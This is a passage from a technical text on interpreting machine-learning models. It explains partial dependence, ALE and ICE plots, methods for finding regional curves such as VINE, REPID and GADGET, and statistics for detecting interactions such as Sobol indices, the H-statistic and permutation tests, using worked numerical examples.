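Her objection concerns models that are correct everywhere, so extrapolation does no harm. In the formula from her simulation, the slope for $X_2$ in any row is $-0.5 + 0.1X_1$. Every row's curve is therefore a straight line, and so is the partial dependence curve, which has a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The ALE curve bends when the features are correlated. With a correlation of −0.9, rows with low $X_2$ tend to have high $X_1$ and therefore steep slopes, so the ALE curve has a slope of 0.86 at $X_2 = 40$ and 0.14 at $X_2 = 60$.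 With a correlation of 0.9, the same model gives slopes of 0.14 at $X_2 = 40$ and 0.86 at $X_2 = 60$.

Grömping argues that ALE wrongly counts part of the interaction as a main effect of $X_2$. Apley and Zhu had anticipated this objection and argued that one should not expect an interaction with a correlated feature to stay out of the main effect. She answers that the same argument would justify binned average plots, which both sides reject as a measure of a feature's effect. She also points out that partial dependence recovers the shape of a feature's factor in a multiplicative model even when features are correlated, while ALE does so only when they are uncorrelated.

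In Grömping's forest with the almost flat partial dependence curve, the ALE curve rose through the middle of the range at roughly the rate of the true relationship, because ALE used only the parts of the model near the data. This result favors ALE, but Grömping is still not confident that ALE always estimates something reasonable. She recommends showing partial dependence plots together with the curves of individual rows and points that mark the actual predictions, so that the reader can see where the model extrapolates.

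The property that Grömping criticizes can be an advantage when testing whether a model uses a feature. With $f = x_1x_2$ and correlated features, the partial dependence curve is flat, but the interaction makes the ALE curve vary, which proves that the model uses $x_1$. Her objection is stronger when the goal is to describe the size and shape of an effect, because the ALE curve for this model is a parabola while every row's own curve is a straight line.

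ALE and partial dependence plots differ only in how they treat correlation. Grömping shows this with a shortcut that saves computation. If we shuffle the feature's column so that it is no longer correlated with the other features, the ALE curve for the shuffled data approximates the partial dependence curve for the original data. The shuffled rows include the same unlikely combinations of feature values that partial dependence uses, so the model again has to extrapolate.

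Hooker and Mentch describe another approach, which Hooker published in 2007. It finds the function of $x_1$ and the function of all the other features whose sum is closest to the model's output, giving more weight to more common inputs. For $f = x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, the function of $x_1$ is $0.4x_1^2$ plus a constant, so the change from 0 to 2 is 1.6. The model's behavior on impossible inputs doesn't affect the result, but the method requires an estimate of how common each combination of features is, which is hard to get when there are many features.

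### Flat curves and proxies

A model can ignore a feature and still treat people differently according to it. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its credit model but keeps postcode, which is strongly correlated with ethnicity. The partial dependence and ALE curves for ethnicity are both flat, which is correct because changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity wouldn't change the score. But average scores may still differ considerably between ethnic groups, because postcode acts as a proxy. A binned average plot is useful here because it would show this gap, but it isn't evidence that the model uses ethnicity.

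In his slides on the subject, the statistician Joshua Loftus distinguishes what a model does with a feature from how the model depends on it. Partial dependence addresses the first by holding the other features constant. The second includes indirect discrimination, so assessing it requires accounting for how features are related in the real world.

In *Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus and co-authors, the analyst supplies a causal model that specifies which features influence which others. When the program changes one feature, it can also change the features that depend on it before running the prediction model, which gives a total dependence curve. If the program instead holds the other features at their observed values, the result is identical to a partial dependence curve.

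Their main example is a model that predicts graduates' starting salaries from parental income and school funding. In a simple version, the predicted salary is 20,000 euros plus twice the funding per pupil, and each additional euro of parental income raises this funding by 0.10 euros. The partial dependence curve for income is flat, because the formula doesn't contain income. The total dependence curve has a slope of 0.2, because an extra 10,000 euros of parental income raises funding per pupil by 1,000 euros, which raises the predicted salary by 2,000 euros.

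Total dependence also differs from a binned average. If the model used only parental income, the binned average for school funding would slope, because well-funded schools have more pupils with rich parents. But the total dependence curve for funding would be flat, since funding doesn't affect the parents' income in this causal model. Total dependence relies on the analyst's assumptions about the causal relationships, and if those are wrong, the curve will be wrong too, even though the program runs the prediction model correctly.

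### When the curve describes a cause

Under certain conditions, a partial dependence curve does describe what would happen in the world if we changed the feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the observation that Friedman's formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects from observational data. Write $Y(v)$ for the outcome if we set feature $j$ to $v$. The adjustment is

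$$E[Y(v)] = E\big[\,E[Y\mid X_j = v,\ X_{-j}]\,\big].$$

The inner expectation is the average real outcome for given values of all the features. If we replace it with the model's prediction, we get the partial dependence curve.

Zhao and Hastie give three requirements for a causal reading. The model must predict well, because its output takes the place of the true average outcome. The analyst needs enough domain knowledge to draw a causal diagram, which shows how the variables affect each other. The analyst also needs suitable visualization tools, such as partial dependence plots and the curves of individual rows.

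Checking whether the other features satisfy the back-door criterion requires the diagram. They must account for the common causes of the plotted feature and the outcome, and the plotted feature must not affect any of the other features. Suppose a model predicts deaths from the dose of a drug, and doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. If the model's features don't include the severity of the illness, predicted deaths may rise with the dose even if the drug helps. Adding severity as a feature removes this distortion, because the curve then averages over the same mix of severities at every dose. In the salary example, the criterion fails for parental income because income affects school funding. Holding funding constant leaves out the part of income's effect that works through schools.

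The formula also needs real data on the combinations it averages over. If every severely ill patient received a high dose, there is no data on how such patients fare on a low one. The model will still return a prediction for severely ill patients on a low dose, as the random forest did in the empty quadrant, and the curve will include it in the average.

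## One curve per input, and curves for subgroups

A partial dependence curve is the average of many curves, one for each row of the dataset. Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing all of them. If effects cancel in the average, some individual curves rise while others fall. Marking one point on each curve helps the reader see where the model extrapolates.

### From a row to a curve

We draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot as follows:

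1. Choose the feature and the grid, as for partial dependence.
2. Take one row, overwrite the feature with each grid value in turn, and run the model each time. Leave the other features alone.
3. Join the outputs. This line is the row's ICE curve.
4. Put a dot on the curve at the row's actual value of the feature.
5. Do the same for the other rows and draw all the curves on the same axes.

The overwriting procedure for partial dependence computes the model's output for each row at each grid value before averaging, so an ICE plot on the same rows and grid takes no extra runs of the model. Scikit-learn's shortcut for trees can't produce ICE curves because it computes only averages.

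Any two points on an ICE curve come from inputs that differ only in the plotted feature, so if even one curve isn't flat, the model uses the feature. If all the curves are flat, each row's output is the same at every grid value, so there are no opposing effects to cancel out in the average. Flat individual curves are therefore much better evidence that the model ignores the feature than a flat average is, though the model could still respond to the feature between grid values or on inputs unlike any row in the dataset.

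### Parallel, fanning and crossing curves

For the model $f = 2a + 3b$, every row's ICE curve for $a$ is a line with a slope of 2, so the curves are parallel. ICE curves are always parallel when the plotted feature has no interactions, because the other features only shift each curve up or down.

If the model is $f = ab$ instead and $b$ is 1, 2 and 6 in three rows, the curves at $a = 0, 1, 2$ have the values 0, 1, 2 in the first row, 0, 2, 4 in the second, and 0, 6, 12 in the third. They fan out because the effect of $a$ has the same direction in every row but a different size.

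Parallel curves never cross, so crossing curves prove an interaction. The feature doesn't necessarily have opposite effects, because a steep rising curve can cross a shallow one that is also rising.

Whether the curves are parallel can depend on the output scale. If a feature always adds 2 to a classifier's log-odds, the curves are parallel on the log-odds scale but usually not on the probability scale.

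On real data, the curves often start at very different heights, which makes it hard to compare their shapes. The centred ICE plot removes these differences by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point $x^*$:

$$f\big(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - f\big(x^*, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big).$$

Goldstein and colleagues find the plot easiest to read when $x^*$ is the lowest or highest observed value of the feature. With the lowest value, every curve starts at zero, and its height at the right end is the total change in that row's prediction. Parallel curves merge into a single line. If some curves end above zero and others below it, moving the feature from its lowest to its highest value raises the prediction for some rows and lowers it for others. One drawback is that an odd prediction at $x^*$ shifts the whole curve, and data are often sparse at the ends of the range.

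R-universe's *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves* demonstrates centred curves with a random forest trained on the Boston housing data. The curves for the average number of rooms diverge above about 6.5 rooms, so the number of rooms interacts with at least one other feature in that range.

The derivative ICE plot shows each curve's slope instead of its height. Without interactions, all rows have the same slope at any given value, so the plot is a single line. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before calculating its slope. Otherwise the curves of a tree model, which consist of flat steps, would have a slope of zero almost everywhere. They also plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value, below the slopes themselves. This standard deviation is largest where the interaction is strongest.

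### Three flat or misleading averages

In one example, Goldstein and colleagues used data from a clinical trial of depression treatments. They trained a model made of many decision trees on the 156 subjects who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, to predict their scores on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks. Lower scores mean milder depression. Besides the treatment, the model used 37 features, such as age, income and earlier medication.

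The partial dependence for treatment was flat, so switching everybody from therapy to paroxetine would not change the average prediction. But for individual subjects, the switch changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points. This spread is almost 20% of the range of observed scores, and Goldstein and colleagues consider it highly clinically significant. When they coloured the lines by marital status, they found that the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married subjects and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

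Someone who saw only the average curve would think the model ignores treatment, even though a doctor who followed its predictions would choose different treatments for different patients. The plot doesn't show that marital status actually affects how patients respond. The model explained about 40% of the variation in scores, but only on its training data, and a flexible model trained on 38 features from 156 subjects can easily learn chance patterns.

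In the Boston data, they trained a random forest and plotted a feature that they describe as the average age of the homes in a neighbourhood. The average curve was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. When they centred the individual curves at the lowest age, the curves spread out in both directions, and the differences between them reached about 14% of the range of actual prices. In the derivative plot, the slope was close to zero in every row up to an age of about 60, then positive in some rows and negative in others. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with more rooms per home than the median, and tended to fall in the others.

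In the wine example, the average predicted score rose with pH, but the predicted scores of many low-alcohol wines fell. Between the lowest and highest pH, the predictions varied by roughly 40% of the range of the scores. The standard deviation of the slopes shrank as pH increased, so alcohol influenced the effect of pH most when pH was low. Goldstein and colleagues caution that a neural network's plots depend heavily on its settings, and they present this one only as an example of what such plots can look like.

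### What the dots show

The dot on each curve marks the real input, and the rest of the curve shows what the model would predict if the feature had a different value. Those altered inputs may still be realistic, because similar real inputs may have dots at those values. Colouring the curves by a second feature helps reveal stretches where a whole colour has no dots, and there the altered inputs may be unrealistic.

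The curves for low-alcohol wines fall at first and then rise at higher pH, but there are no dots on the rising part. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the rise is an extrapolation, probably influenced by the upward trend among high-alcohol wines. Without the dots, a reader might have reported a U-shaped effect.

They found something similar in a random forest that predicts diabetes from seven features, trained on data from 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had the disease. On average, the predicted log-odds of diabetes rose with triceps skin thickness, a proxy for obesity. But many individual curves stayed flat, and others rose much more than the average. The highest curves belonged mainly to younger people, for whom the predicted effect of very thick skin was an extrapolation.

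In the depression trial, each patient's line runs from the treatment they received, marked with a dot, to the one they did not. The line's purpose is to show the prediction at the other end, which estimates how the same patient would have fared on that treatment.

### Clustering the curves

Colouring works only if the analyst guesses which second feature matters. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) automates the search for that feature. It first groups rows whose ICE curves have similar slopes. For each group, it trains a one-split decision tree to distinguish the group's rows from all the others, and uses the split to describe the group, for example "not a working day". It merges groups with almost identical descriptions and draws the average curve of each remaining group next to the partial dependence curve.

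In a model of bike rentals, the overall curve shows a large jump in predicted rentals at around 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The group curves show that the jump is larger in the late afternoon and evening, while predictions for the morning and early afternoon stay mostly flat until it gets very hot.

Britton tested VINE with gradient boosting models on data from 442 diabetes patients, 506 Boston neighbourhoods and 17,379 hours of bike rentals. The descriptions fitted VINE's groups much more accurately than they fitted groups of random rows. Between 60.5% and 65.7% of the descriptions used one of the three features that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature, according to an established statistic. Random choice of features would have given 23% to 30%. The other descriptions may still be right, because an interaction can be strong in a narrow range and weak overall.

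Britton also measured how well one could reconstruct the model's predictions from the plots alone. For each row, a program reads off the centred height of the relevant curve for every feature and adds these heights to the mean prediction. VINE's curves gave better reconstructions than partial dependence on all three datasets, and better ones than the row's own ICE curves on two of them. The ICE result is surprising because ICE curves contain more detail. Britton suspects that averaging within a group removes instabilities.

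Another possible reason is that adding up ICE curves counts interactions more than once. If $f = x_1x_2$ and both features average zero, the centred ICE curve for $x_1$ in any row equals $x_1x_2$ at the row's actual value, and so does the curve for $x_2$. Their sum is $2x_1x_2$, while the two partial dependence curves add up to 0, so both reconstructions are off by $x_1x_2$. The test therefore penalizes ICE plots for errors that come from adding the curves, which is correct only when there are no interactions.

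In *REPID*, Herbinger and colleagues criticize VINE because the analyst has to choose the number of clusters. On their test function, VINE separated the curves sensibly with two clusters. When the number was set to five, VINE merged them into three, and some of those still contained curves with clearly different slopes. VINE also finds each cluster's description separately, so a row may match two descriptions or none.

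### Splitting the data so that the curves agree

REPID looks for the description and the group in a single step. It centres each ICE curve by subtracting the curve's own average over the grid, then tries every possible split of the data on every other feature. For a group $G$ of rows, it measures disagreement as

$$R(G) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i\in G}\Big(f^c\big(v_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \overline{f^c_G}(v_k)\Big)^2,$$

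where $f^c$ is a row's centred curve, $\overline{f^c_G}$ is the average of the centred curves in the group, and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the grid values. The program chooses the split with the lowest total disagreement in the two resulting groups. It then splits each group again in the same way until further splits bring little improvement or the groups become too small.

We can follow one split in the simulated example where the effects of $X_2$ cancel. Suppose there are 1,000 rows, spread evenly over the range of each feature, and the grid for $X_2$ is −1, 0 and 1. Each of the 500 rows with negative $X_3$ has a centred curve with values 5, 0 and −5, and each of the other 500 has one with values −5, 0 and 5. The average of all the curves is zero at every grid point, so each row contributes $25 + 0 + 25 = 50$ to the disagreement, and the total is 50,000.

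| Split | Average slopes in the two groups | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50,000 |
| $X_1$ at 0 | 0 and 0 | 50,000 |
| $X_3$ at 0.5 | −1.67 and 5 | 33,333 |
| $X_3$ at 0 | −5 and 5 | 0 |

Splitting on $X_1$ doesn't help because both groups still contain equal numbers of rising and falling curves. If we split $X_3$ at 0.5, every curve in the upper group has a slope of 5, but the lower group is still mixed. If we split it at 0, all the curves within each group are identical. REPID would choose this split and replace the flat line with two regional curves, one with slope −5 for negative $X_3$ and one with slope 5 for the rest.

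The curve for $X_3$ is harder to repair. Each row's output jumps by $10X_2$ when $X_3$ crosses zero, so the jumps range from −10 to 10. Splitting at $X_2 = 0$ gives regional curves with average jumps of −5 and 5, but the individual jumps still range from −10 to 0 in one region and from 0 to 10 in the other. The split removes 75% of the disagreement, and splitting each half again raises this to about 94%. When one feature's effect changes gradually with another feature's value, a few regions can only approximate the interaction.

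Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID with a random forest trained on 500 rows from their test function, in which the slope for $x_2$ is −8, 0, 8 or 16. REPID first split on $x_3$, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement, and then on $x_1$ in both groups, which removed another 14%. For the true function, these shares would be 80% and 20%. REPID found the right features in the right order, and its shares differ slightly because it describes the forest rather than the true function.

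A harder simulation had ten features, five of which interacted with the plotted one. REPID found only true interactions over 30 repetitions, both with a GAM and with XGBoost. However, Herbinger and colleagues had specified which features could interact in both models, and models in practice are usually fitted without that information. The test therefore shows that REPID can recover what a well-specified model has learned.

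The REPID paper also applies the method to a random forest that predicts which of 891 Titanic passengers survived. The overall curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. The regional curves show that this shape fits men in the middle and lower classes, whose predicted chances of survival drop steeply between childhood and their twenties. For women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, predicted survival is high at every age. For women with cheap tickets in the lowest class, it falls with age. Splitting the passengers into these regions removed 64% of the disagreement between their individual curves, so the regional curves still leave out more than a third of it.

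### Several features and other kinds of plot

REPID produces a different set of regions for every feature it plots, so the regions are hard to compare across features. Herbinger and colleagues later extended the method in GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features. GADGET adds up the disagreement over all the features of interest and chooses the split that reduces the total most. It can also split on the feature being plotted.

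This solves the problem with $X_3$. If we split the data at $X_3 = 0$ and draw each region's curve for $X_3$ only over that region's range, the jump no longer appears in either curve. Herbinger and colleagues tried GADGET on a similar function, in which the slope for $X_1$ is −3 or 3 depending on the sign of $X_3$. They trained a small neural network on 500 rows, and GADGET split at $X_3 = -0.003$. This single split removed 98.6% of the disagreement for $X_1$ and 99% for all three features together.

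If a few splits remove nearly all the disagreement, the model is approximately additive within each region. The regional curves then describe almost completely how the model responds to these features in each region.

GADGET also works with other plots, as long as they are built from local effects that depend only on the plotted feature's main effect and its interactions. For accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, it compares the small changes in output within each interval. For SHAP dependence plots, it compares Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features. The regional curves in a SHAP plot can be less steep than the ICE curves because Shapley values split an interaction among the features involved. In the example with slopes of −3 and 3, the SHAP curves are half as steep.

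### What these plots can miss

With several thousand rows, the lines in an ICE plot merge into a solid band, so Goldstein and colleagues drew curves for only a fraction of the wines. But a small sample of curves can easily miss a rule that affects few rows. It's safer to compute all the curves, sort them by the difference between their highest and lowest points, and make sure the plot includes the ones that vary most.

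Regional curves can also hide rare effects. Herbinger and colleagues required at least 30 passengers per region in the Titanic example, so an effect limited to 20 passengers could not have had its own curve. Without a minimum size, the program might create regions that reflect only a few unusual rows. VINE in particular is slow on large datasets because it compares every pair of curves. Britton reports that it takes at least several minutes on more than 50,000 rows.

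The programs can describe a region only with the features they are given. In the example with slopes of −5 and 5, if the analyst lets GADGET split only on $X_1$, no split will separate the curves for $X_2$. The ICE plot would still show them crossing, but the analyst wouldn't learn why. A region's description can also mislead if it uses a stand-in for the real reason. Perhaps marital status matters in the depression model only because it is related to how much support patients have at home, which the 37 features might not measure directly.

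GADGET may also split on features that are not part of the true interaction. In one simulation, $X_1$ interacted with $X_2$, and $X_3$ was nearly a copy of $X_2$. When Herbinger and colleagues allowed splits on all four features, GADGET also split on $X_3$ and sometimes on $X_4$, which had no effect on the outcome. They developed a companion test that selects the interacting features beforehand.

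VINE and REPID both use ICE curves, which include predictions for impossible inputs. VINE found that predicted bike rentals were unusually low when the season was spring and the month was between July and December, a combination that no real day has. Britton suggests using such findings to debug the model, for example by removing one of the two overlapping features.

Extrapolation can even change where the program splits. Herbinger and colleagues proved that, for a given model, correlation between the plotted feature and the others does not affect REPID's splits. But correlation can affect what the model learns about regions without data. To test this, they repeated the example with slopes of −3 and 3 for different correlations between $X_1$ and $X_3$. They trained neural networks on 1,000 rows and ran each setting 30 times. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split on $X_3$ first,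 as it should. At 0.9, it did so in only 70% of the runs with ICE curves, but in all of them with ALE. The networks still predicted well, with a mean squared error of 0.104, compared with 0.09 from noise alone.

ALE is therefore the better choice for GADGET when features are strongly correlated, although it tends to create more regions. In another simulation, where the features were independent, five regions were enough to describe the true function. GADGET typically found five regions with ICE curves, but with ALE it found seven for XGBoost models and nine for random forests.

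## Statistics that detect what the average misses

A model with hundreds of features has hundreds of ICE plots, and few people will look at all of them. One number per feature can show which plots are worth checking, as long as opposite effects can't cancel in the calculation.

### Changing the feature and counting the changes

The most direct test of whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature in every row and compare the outputs before and after. We leave the other features alone and record the share of rows whose output changes, together with the mean absolute change

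$$D_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|f\big(\tilde x_j^{(i)},x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)-f\big(x_j^{(i)},x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\Big|,$$

where $\tilde x_j^{(i)}$ is the new value in row $i$. Absolute changes cannot cancel because none of them is negative, so their mean is zero only if the output stays the same in every row. In the simulated example with slopes of 5 and −5, the changes average 0 when we move $X_2$ from −1 to 1, but their absolute values average 10.

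If we change the feature from one value to another in every row, the mean absolute change in the predictions is at least as large as the difference between the partial dependence curve's heights at those values. The test therefore detects any slope that the curve would show. A change in even one row's prediction proves that the model uses the feature, as a slope does.

It helps to report both the mean absolute change and the share of applicants whose scores change. In the credit model that deducts 10 points for self-employment from applicants over 75, the mean absolute change is only 0.1, which looks negligible by itself, but all of it comes from 1% of the applicants.

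For a yes/no feature, we can switch every row to the other value. For a numerical feature, we can take the new value from another random row, and repeat this several times per row to reduce the risk of missing a narrow effect. It's worth separately trying special values, such as the default salary of 60,000 in the fraud example.

If the output doesn't change in any of 1,000 randomly drawn rows, we can be 95% confident that this kind of change affects fewer than 0.3% of inputs in the population. If it affected 0.3% of them, the output would stay the same in all 1,000 rows only about 5% of the time.

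The test needs an adjustment if the model's output is random, because random differences don't cancel in a mean of absolute values either. If the outputs of repeated runs on one input follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, two runs differ by about 3.4 on average. We therefore have to compare the mean absolute change with the average absolute difference between two runs on identical inputs.

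### Main and total effect shares

Engineers often want to know how much of the variation in a simulation's output comes from each input. For this they use Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide the output's variance among the terms of the functional ANOVA decomposition. If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. For three features,

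$$\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]=V_1+V_2+V_3+V_{12}+V_{13}+V_{23}+V_{123},$$

where $V_{12}$, for example, is the variance of the interaction term $g_{12}$. The main effect share $S_1$ counts only the first feature's own term, while the total effect share $T_1$ counts every term that contains the feature:

$$S_1=\frac{V_1}{\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]},\qquad T_1=\frac{V_1+V_{12}+V_{13}+V_{123}}{\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]}.$$

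The main effect is the centred partial dependence curve, so $V_1$ is the variance of that curve, weighted by how often each feature value occurs. The difference $T_1-S_1$ is the share of the model's output variance that comes from the feature's interactions, and none of it appears in the curve. If the difference is zero, the feature has no interactions, and we can read its partial dependence curve as we would in an additive model.

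We can estimate the total share without computing any of the terms. As in the direct test, we replace the feature in each row with a fresh random draw $X_j'$, but we square the changes:

$$T_j=\frac{E\Big[\big(f(X_j',X_{-j})-f(X_j,X_{-j})\big)^2\Big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]}.$$

This works because half the mean squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance. Here the draws are outputs for the same row with different values of feature $j$, so half their mean squared difference measures how much the output varies when only that feature changes.

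In the simulated example without noise, the model is $0.2X_1+5X_2\cdot s$, where $s$ is 1 if $X_3$ is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Each feature has a variance of 1/3, so the first term contributes $0.04/3\approx 0.013$ to the variance of the model's output and the second contributes $25/3\approx 8.33$. The table also shows the direct test with new values from random rows.

| Feature | Rows that change | Mean absolute change | Main effect share | Total effect share |
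|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 100% | 0.13 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| $X_2$ | 100% | 3.33 | 0 | 99.8% |
| $X_3$ | 50% | 2.50 | 0 | 99.8% |

The only feature with a sloping curve, $X_1$, accounts for 0.16% of the variance. The total shares add up to almost 200% because the interaction between $X_2$ and $X_3$ counts towards both.

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) estimated these shares from a million random samples in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*. Their total shares, 0.997 for $X_2$ and 0.998 for $X_3$, were close to the exact values. But they estimated a main share of 0.004 for $X_2$, where the exact value is 0, and 0.001 for $X_1$, where it is 0.0016. Small shares are therefore unreliable even with a very large sample, and are a poor basis for ranking features.

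They also computed the shares for a version of the five-feature test function with the sine. The two features inside the sine each had a main share of about 0.20 and a total share of about 0.27. For each of the other three, the main and total shares were equal. The five main shares add up to 0.92, so the partial dependence curves describe about 92% of the function's variance. This sum is a useful check on any set of curves from independent features. The sum is 0.0016 in the example with cancelling slopes.

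A feature with a small total share can still be harmful, because rare effects contribute little to the variance. Suppose credit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and 10% of applicants of every age are self-employed. Deducting 10 points from self-employed applicants over 75 then gives employment status a total share of 0.04%. The direct test is better at finding such a rule because it shows how large the change is in the rows where the rule applies.

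### The H-statistic

The total share shows that a feature interacts, but not with which other features. In 2008, Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed the H-statistic, which measures interactions from partial dependence and has a version for pairs. It uses the joint partial dependence $PD_{jk}$, which we compute by overwriting two columns at once. If features $j$ and $k$ don't interact, the centred joint function is the sum of the two centred curves. The pairwise statistic measures how far it departs from that sum:

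$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_{i}\Big(PD_{jk}^c\big(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)}\big)-PD_j^c\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)-PD_k^c\big(x_k^{(i)}\big)\Big)^2}{\sum_{i}PD_{jk}^c\big(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

The superscript $c$ means that we have subtracted the function's mean. The total version compares the model's output with the curve for feature $j$ plus the joint partial dependence on all the other features:

$$H_{j}^2=\frac{\sum_{i}\Big(f^c\big(x^{(i)}\big)-PD_j^c\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)-PD_{-j}^c\big(x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\Big)^2}{\sum_{i}f^c\big(x^{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

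In the simulated example, the joint partial dependence on $X_2$ and $X_3$ is $5X_2\cdot s$, and both single curves are zero. The numerator of the pairwise statistic therefore equals the denominator, so $H^2=1$ and the joint effect is entirely an interaction. $H^2$ is 0 for either feature paired with $X_1$. The total statistic for $X_2$ is 0.998. With independent features, the total $H_j^2$ in a large dataset is $T_j-S_j$, the part of the variance that the feature's curve leaves out.

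A known fault of the pairwise version is that it can be large just because the two features have small main effects. For independent features, it equals $V_{jk}/(V_j+V_k+V_{jk})$. In the model $f=100a+0.1bc$, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction between $b$ and $c$ makes up a millionth of the output's variance, but $H^2$ for the pair is 1. Trained models can easily contain tiny accidental interactions like this between features that hardly matter.

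Inglis and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the denominator, and their package vivid offers this unnormalised version. The square root of the numerator's mean over the rows is in the units of the output. It is 0.1 for $b$ and $c$, in a model whose output has a standard deviation of 100. For $X_2$ and $X_3$, in a different model, it is 2.89, about as large as the standard deviation of that model's output. The package draws a heatmap with each feature's importance on the diagonal and the interactions between pairs in the other cells.

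Even the total version has no natural cutoff between a real interaction and a negligible one. Herbinger and colleagues showed this with the simulation in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ interacted and $X_3$ was nearly a copy of $X_2$. The trained models' statistic was above zero even for the irrelevant $X_4$, and depending on the cutoff, an analyst could have counted $X_3$ as an interacting feature.

### Scoring each ICE curve before averaging

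The flatness score is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve. Palar and colleagues instead compute the standard deviation of each row's ICE curve first and then average these numbers. Rising and falling curves both have positive standard deviations, so opposite effects no longer cancel. They also report how much the standard deviations differ between rows.

| Feature | Flatness score | Mean of the ICE scores | Spread of the ICE scores |
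|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |

These estimates for the simulated example come from 10,000 ICE curves per feature. Unlike the flatness score, the mean ICE score correctly identifies $X_2$ and $X_3$ as important.

The spread is supposed to reveal interactions, but it is zero for $X_2$ because every ICE curve is a line with a slope of 5 or −5, and all these lines have the same standard deviation. Palar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the curves.

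We can also compare the mean ICE score with the flatness score. The mean is never smaller, because an average of curves can't vary more than the curves do on average. A larger mean proves an interaction, but equal scores don't rule one out. For example, if an insurance model multiplies a factor for age by a positive factor for area, the two scores for age are equal even though the features interact. The spread is above zero, though, because the ICE curves are steeper in expensive areas. We can conclude that the curves are parallel only if the scores are equal and the spread is zero, and then only for the rows and grid values we used.

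For independent features, the ICE scores also give the numerator of the total effect share, $T_j\cdot\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]$, which equals the square of their mean plus the square of their spread. In the example, the exact values give $2.89^2+0^2$ for $X_2$ and $2.5^2+1.44^2$ for $X_3$, and both equal 8.33. The two features therefore have the same total share, but $X_2$ has the higher mean score because its effect is equally large in every row, while the effect of $X_3$ is large in some rows and almost absent in others.

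A third measure is the correlation between each ICE curve and the partial dependence curve. If the correlations vary widely, the average curve has the wrong shape for many rows. The correlation is undefined when the average curve is exactly flat, and Palar and colleagues skip it when the flatness score is below 0.5% of the mean ICE score. This rule excludes $X_2$ and $X_3$, though such a small ratio is a sign that effects are cancelling.

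They tried the measures on a model that predicts the drag of 510 wing profiles at 13 angles of attack. The model explained 99.4% of the variance on test data. Increasing one shape parameter of the lower surface raised predicted drag at positive angles of attack and lowered it at smaller ones. For this parameter, the correlations between the ICE curves and the average curve had a standard deviation of 0.83. For the angle of attack, which had the largest effect on drag, the standard deviation was 0.01, so its average curve describes the trend well for nearly every profile.

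Like the pairwise H-statistic, the correlation measure can be large when the effect is tiny. In a model of the bending load on a wind turbine's tower, the correlations varied most for the wave period and the direction between wind and platform, two features that hardly affected the load.

### Could the interaction be due to chance?

Every measure so far describes the fitted model, and we don't need a significance test to establish what the model contains. But the model may have learned an interaction from noise in its training data. We can check by comparing the interaction's strength with what the same training procedure produces from data without an interaction.

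Goldstein and colleagues do this with a visual lineup, in which a viewer tries to pick out the real ICE plot from among plots of artificial data:

1. Fit an additive model of the form $g(x_j)+h(x_{-j})$ to the data, and keep the differences between its predictions and the actual outcomes.
2. Create artificial outcomes by adding these differences back to the predictions in a random order, or by flipping their signs at random. The expected outcomes now follow the additive model, so feature $j$ has no interactions in them.
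3. Train the original type of model on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Do this 19 times and insert the real plot at a random position.
5. Ask the viewer which plot looks different.

If the true relationship has no interaction with feature $j$, the real plot should look like the others, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct choice therefore has a p-value of 0.05. A smaller p-value requires more plots. The test also depends on how well the additive model in the first step describes the data.

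In the depression trial, Goldstein and colleagues could clearly identify the real plot for treatment among the 20, and they rejected the hypothesis that treatment has the same effect on every patient. This makes it less likely that the model's interaction came from noise, a serious concern with only 156 subjects. However, they judged the plots themselves, and the result would be more convincing if someone who had never seen the real plot had identified it.

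The result for the wines was weaker. The real plot for pH was one of the two most extreme, but a viewer could easily have confused it with the other. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that they have only modest evidence that the network's interactions differ from those it might have learned from data with no real interactions. The network still has the pattern for low-alcohol wines, but the tasters' ratings may not follow it.

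### A permutation test for interactions

The lineup requires a person to look at plots for every feature. Herbinger and colleagues published an automatic alternative together with GADGET, called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection). It uses the same disagreement measure as GADGET:

1. Compute the disagreement for every feature in the original model.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the rows. This breaks their connection with the features but keeps the correlations among the features.
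3. Train the same type of model on the shuffled data and compute the disagreement for every feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. Select the features whose original disagreement is higher than about 95% of their values from the shuffled data.

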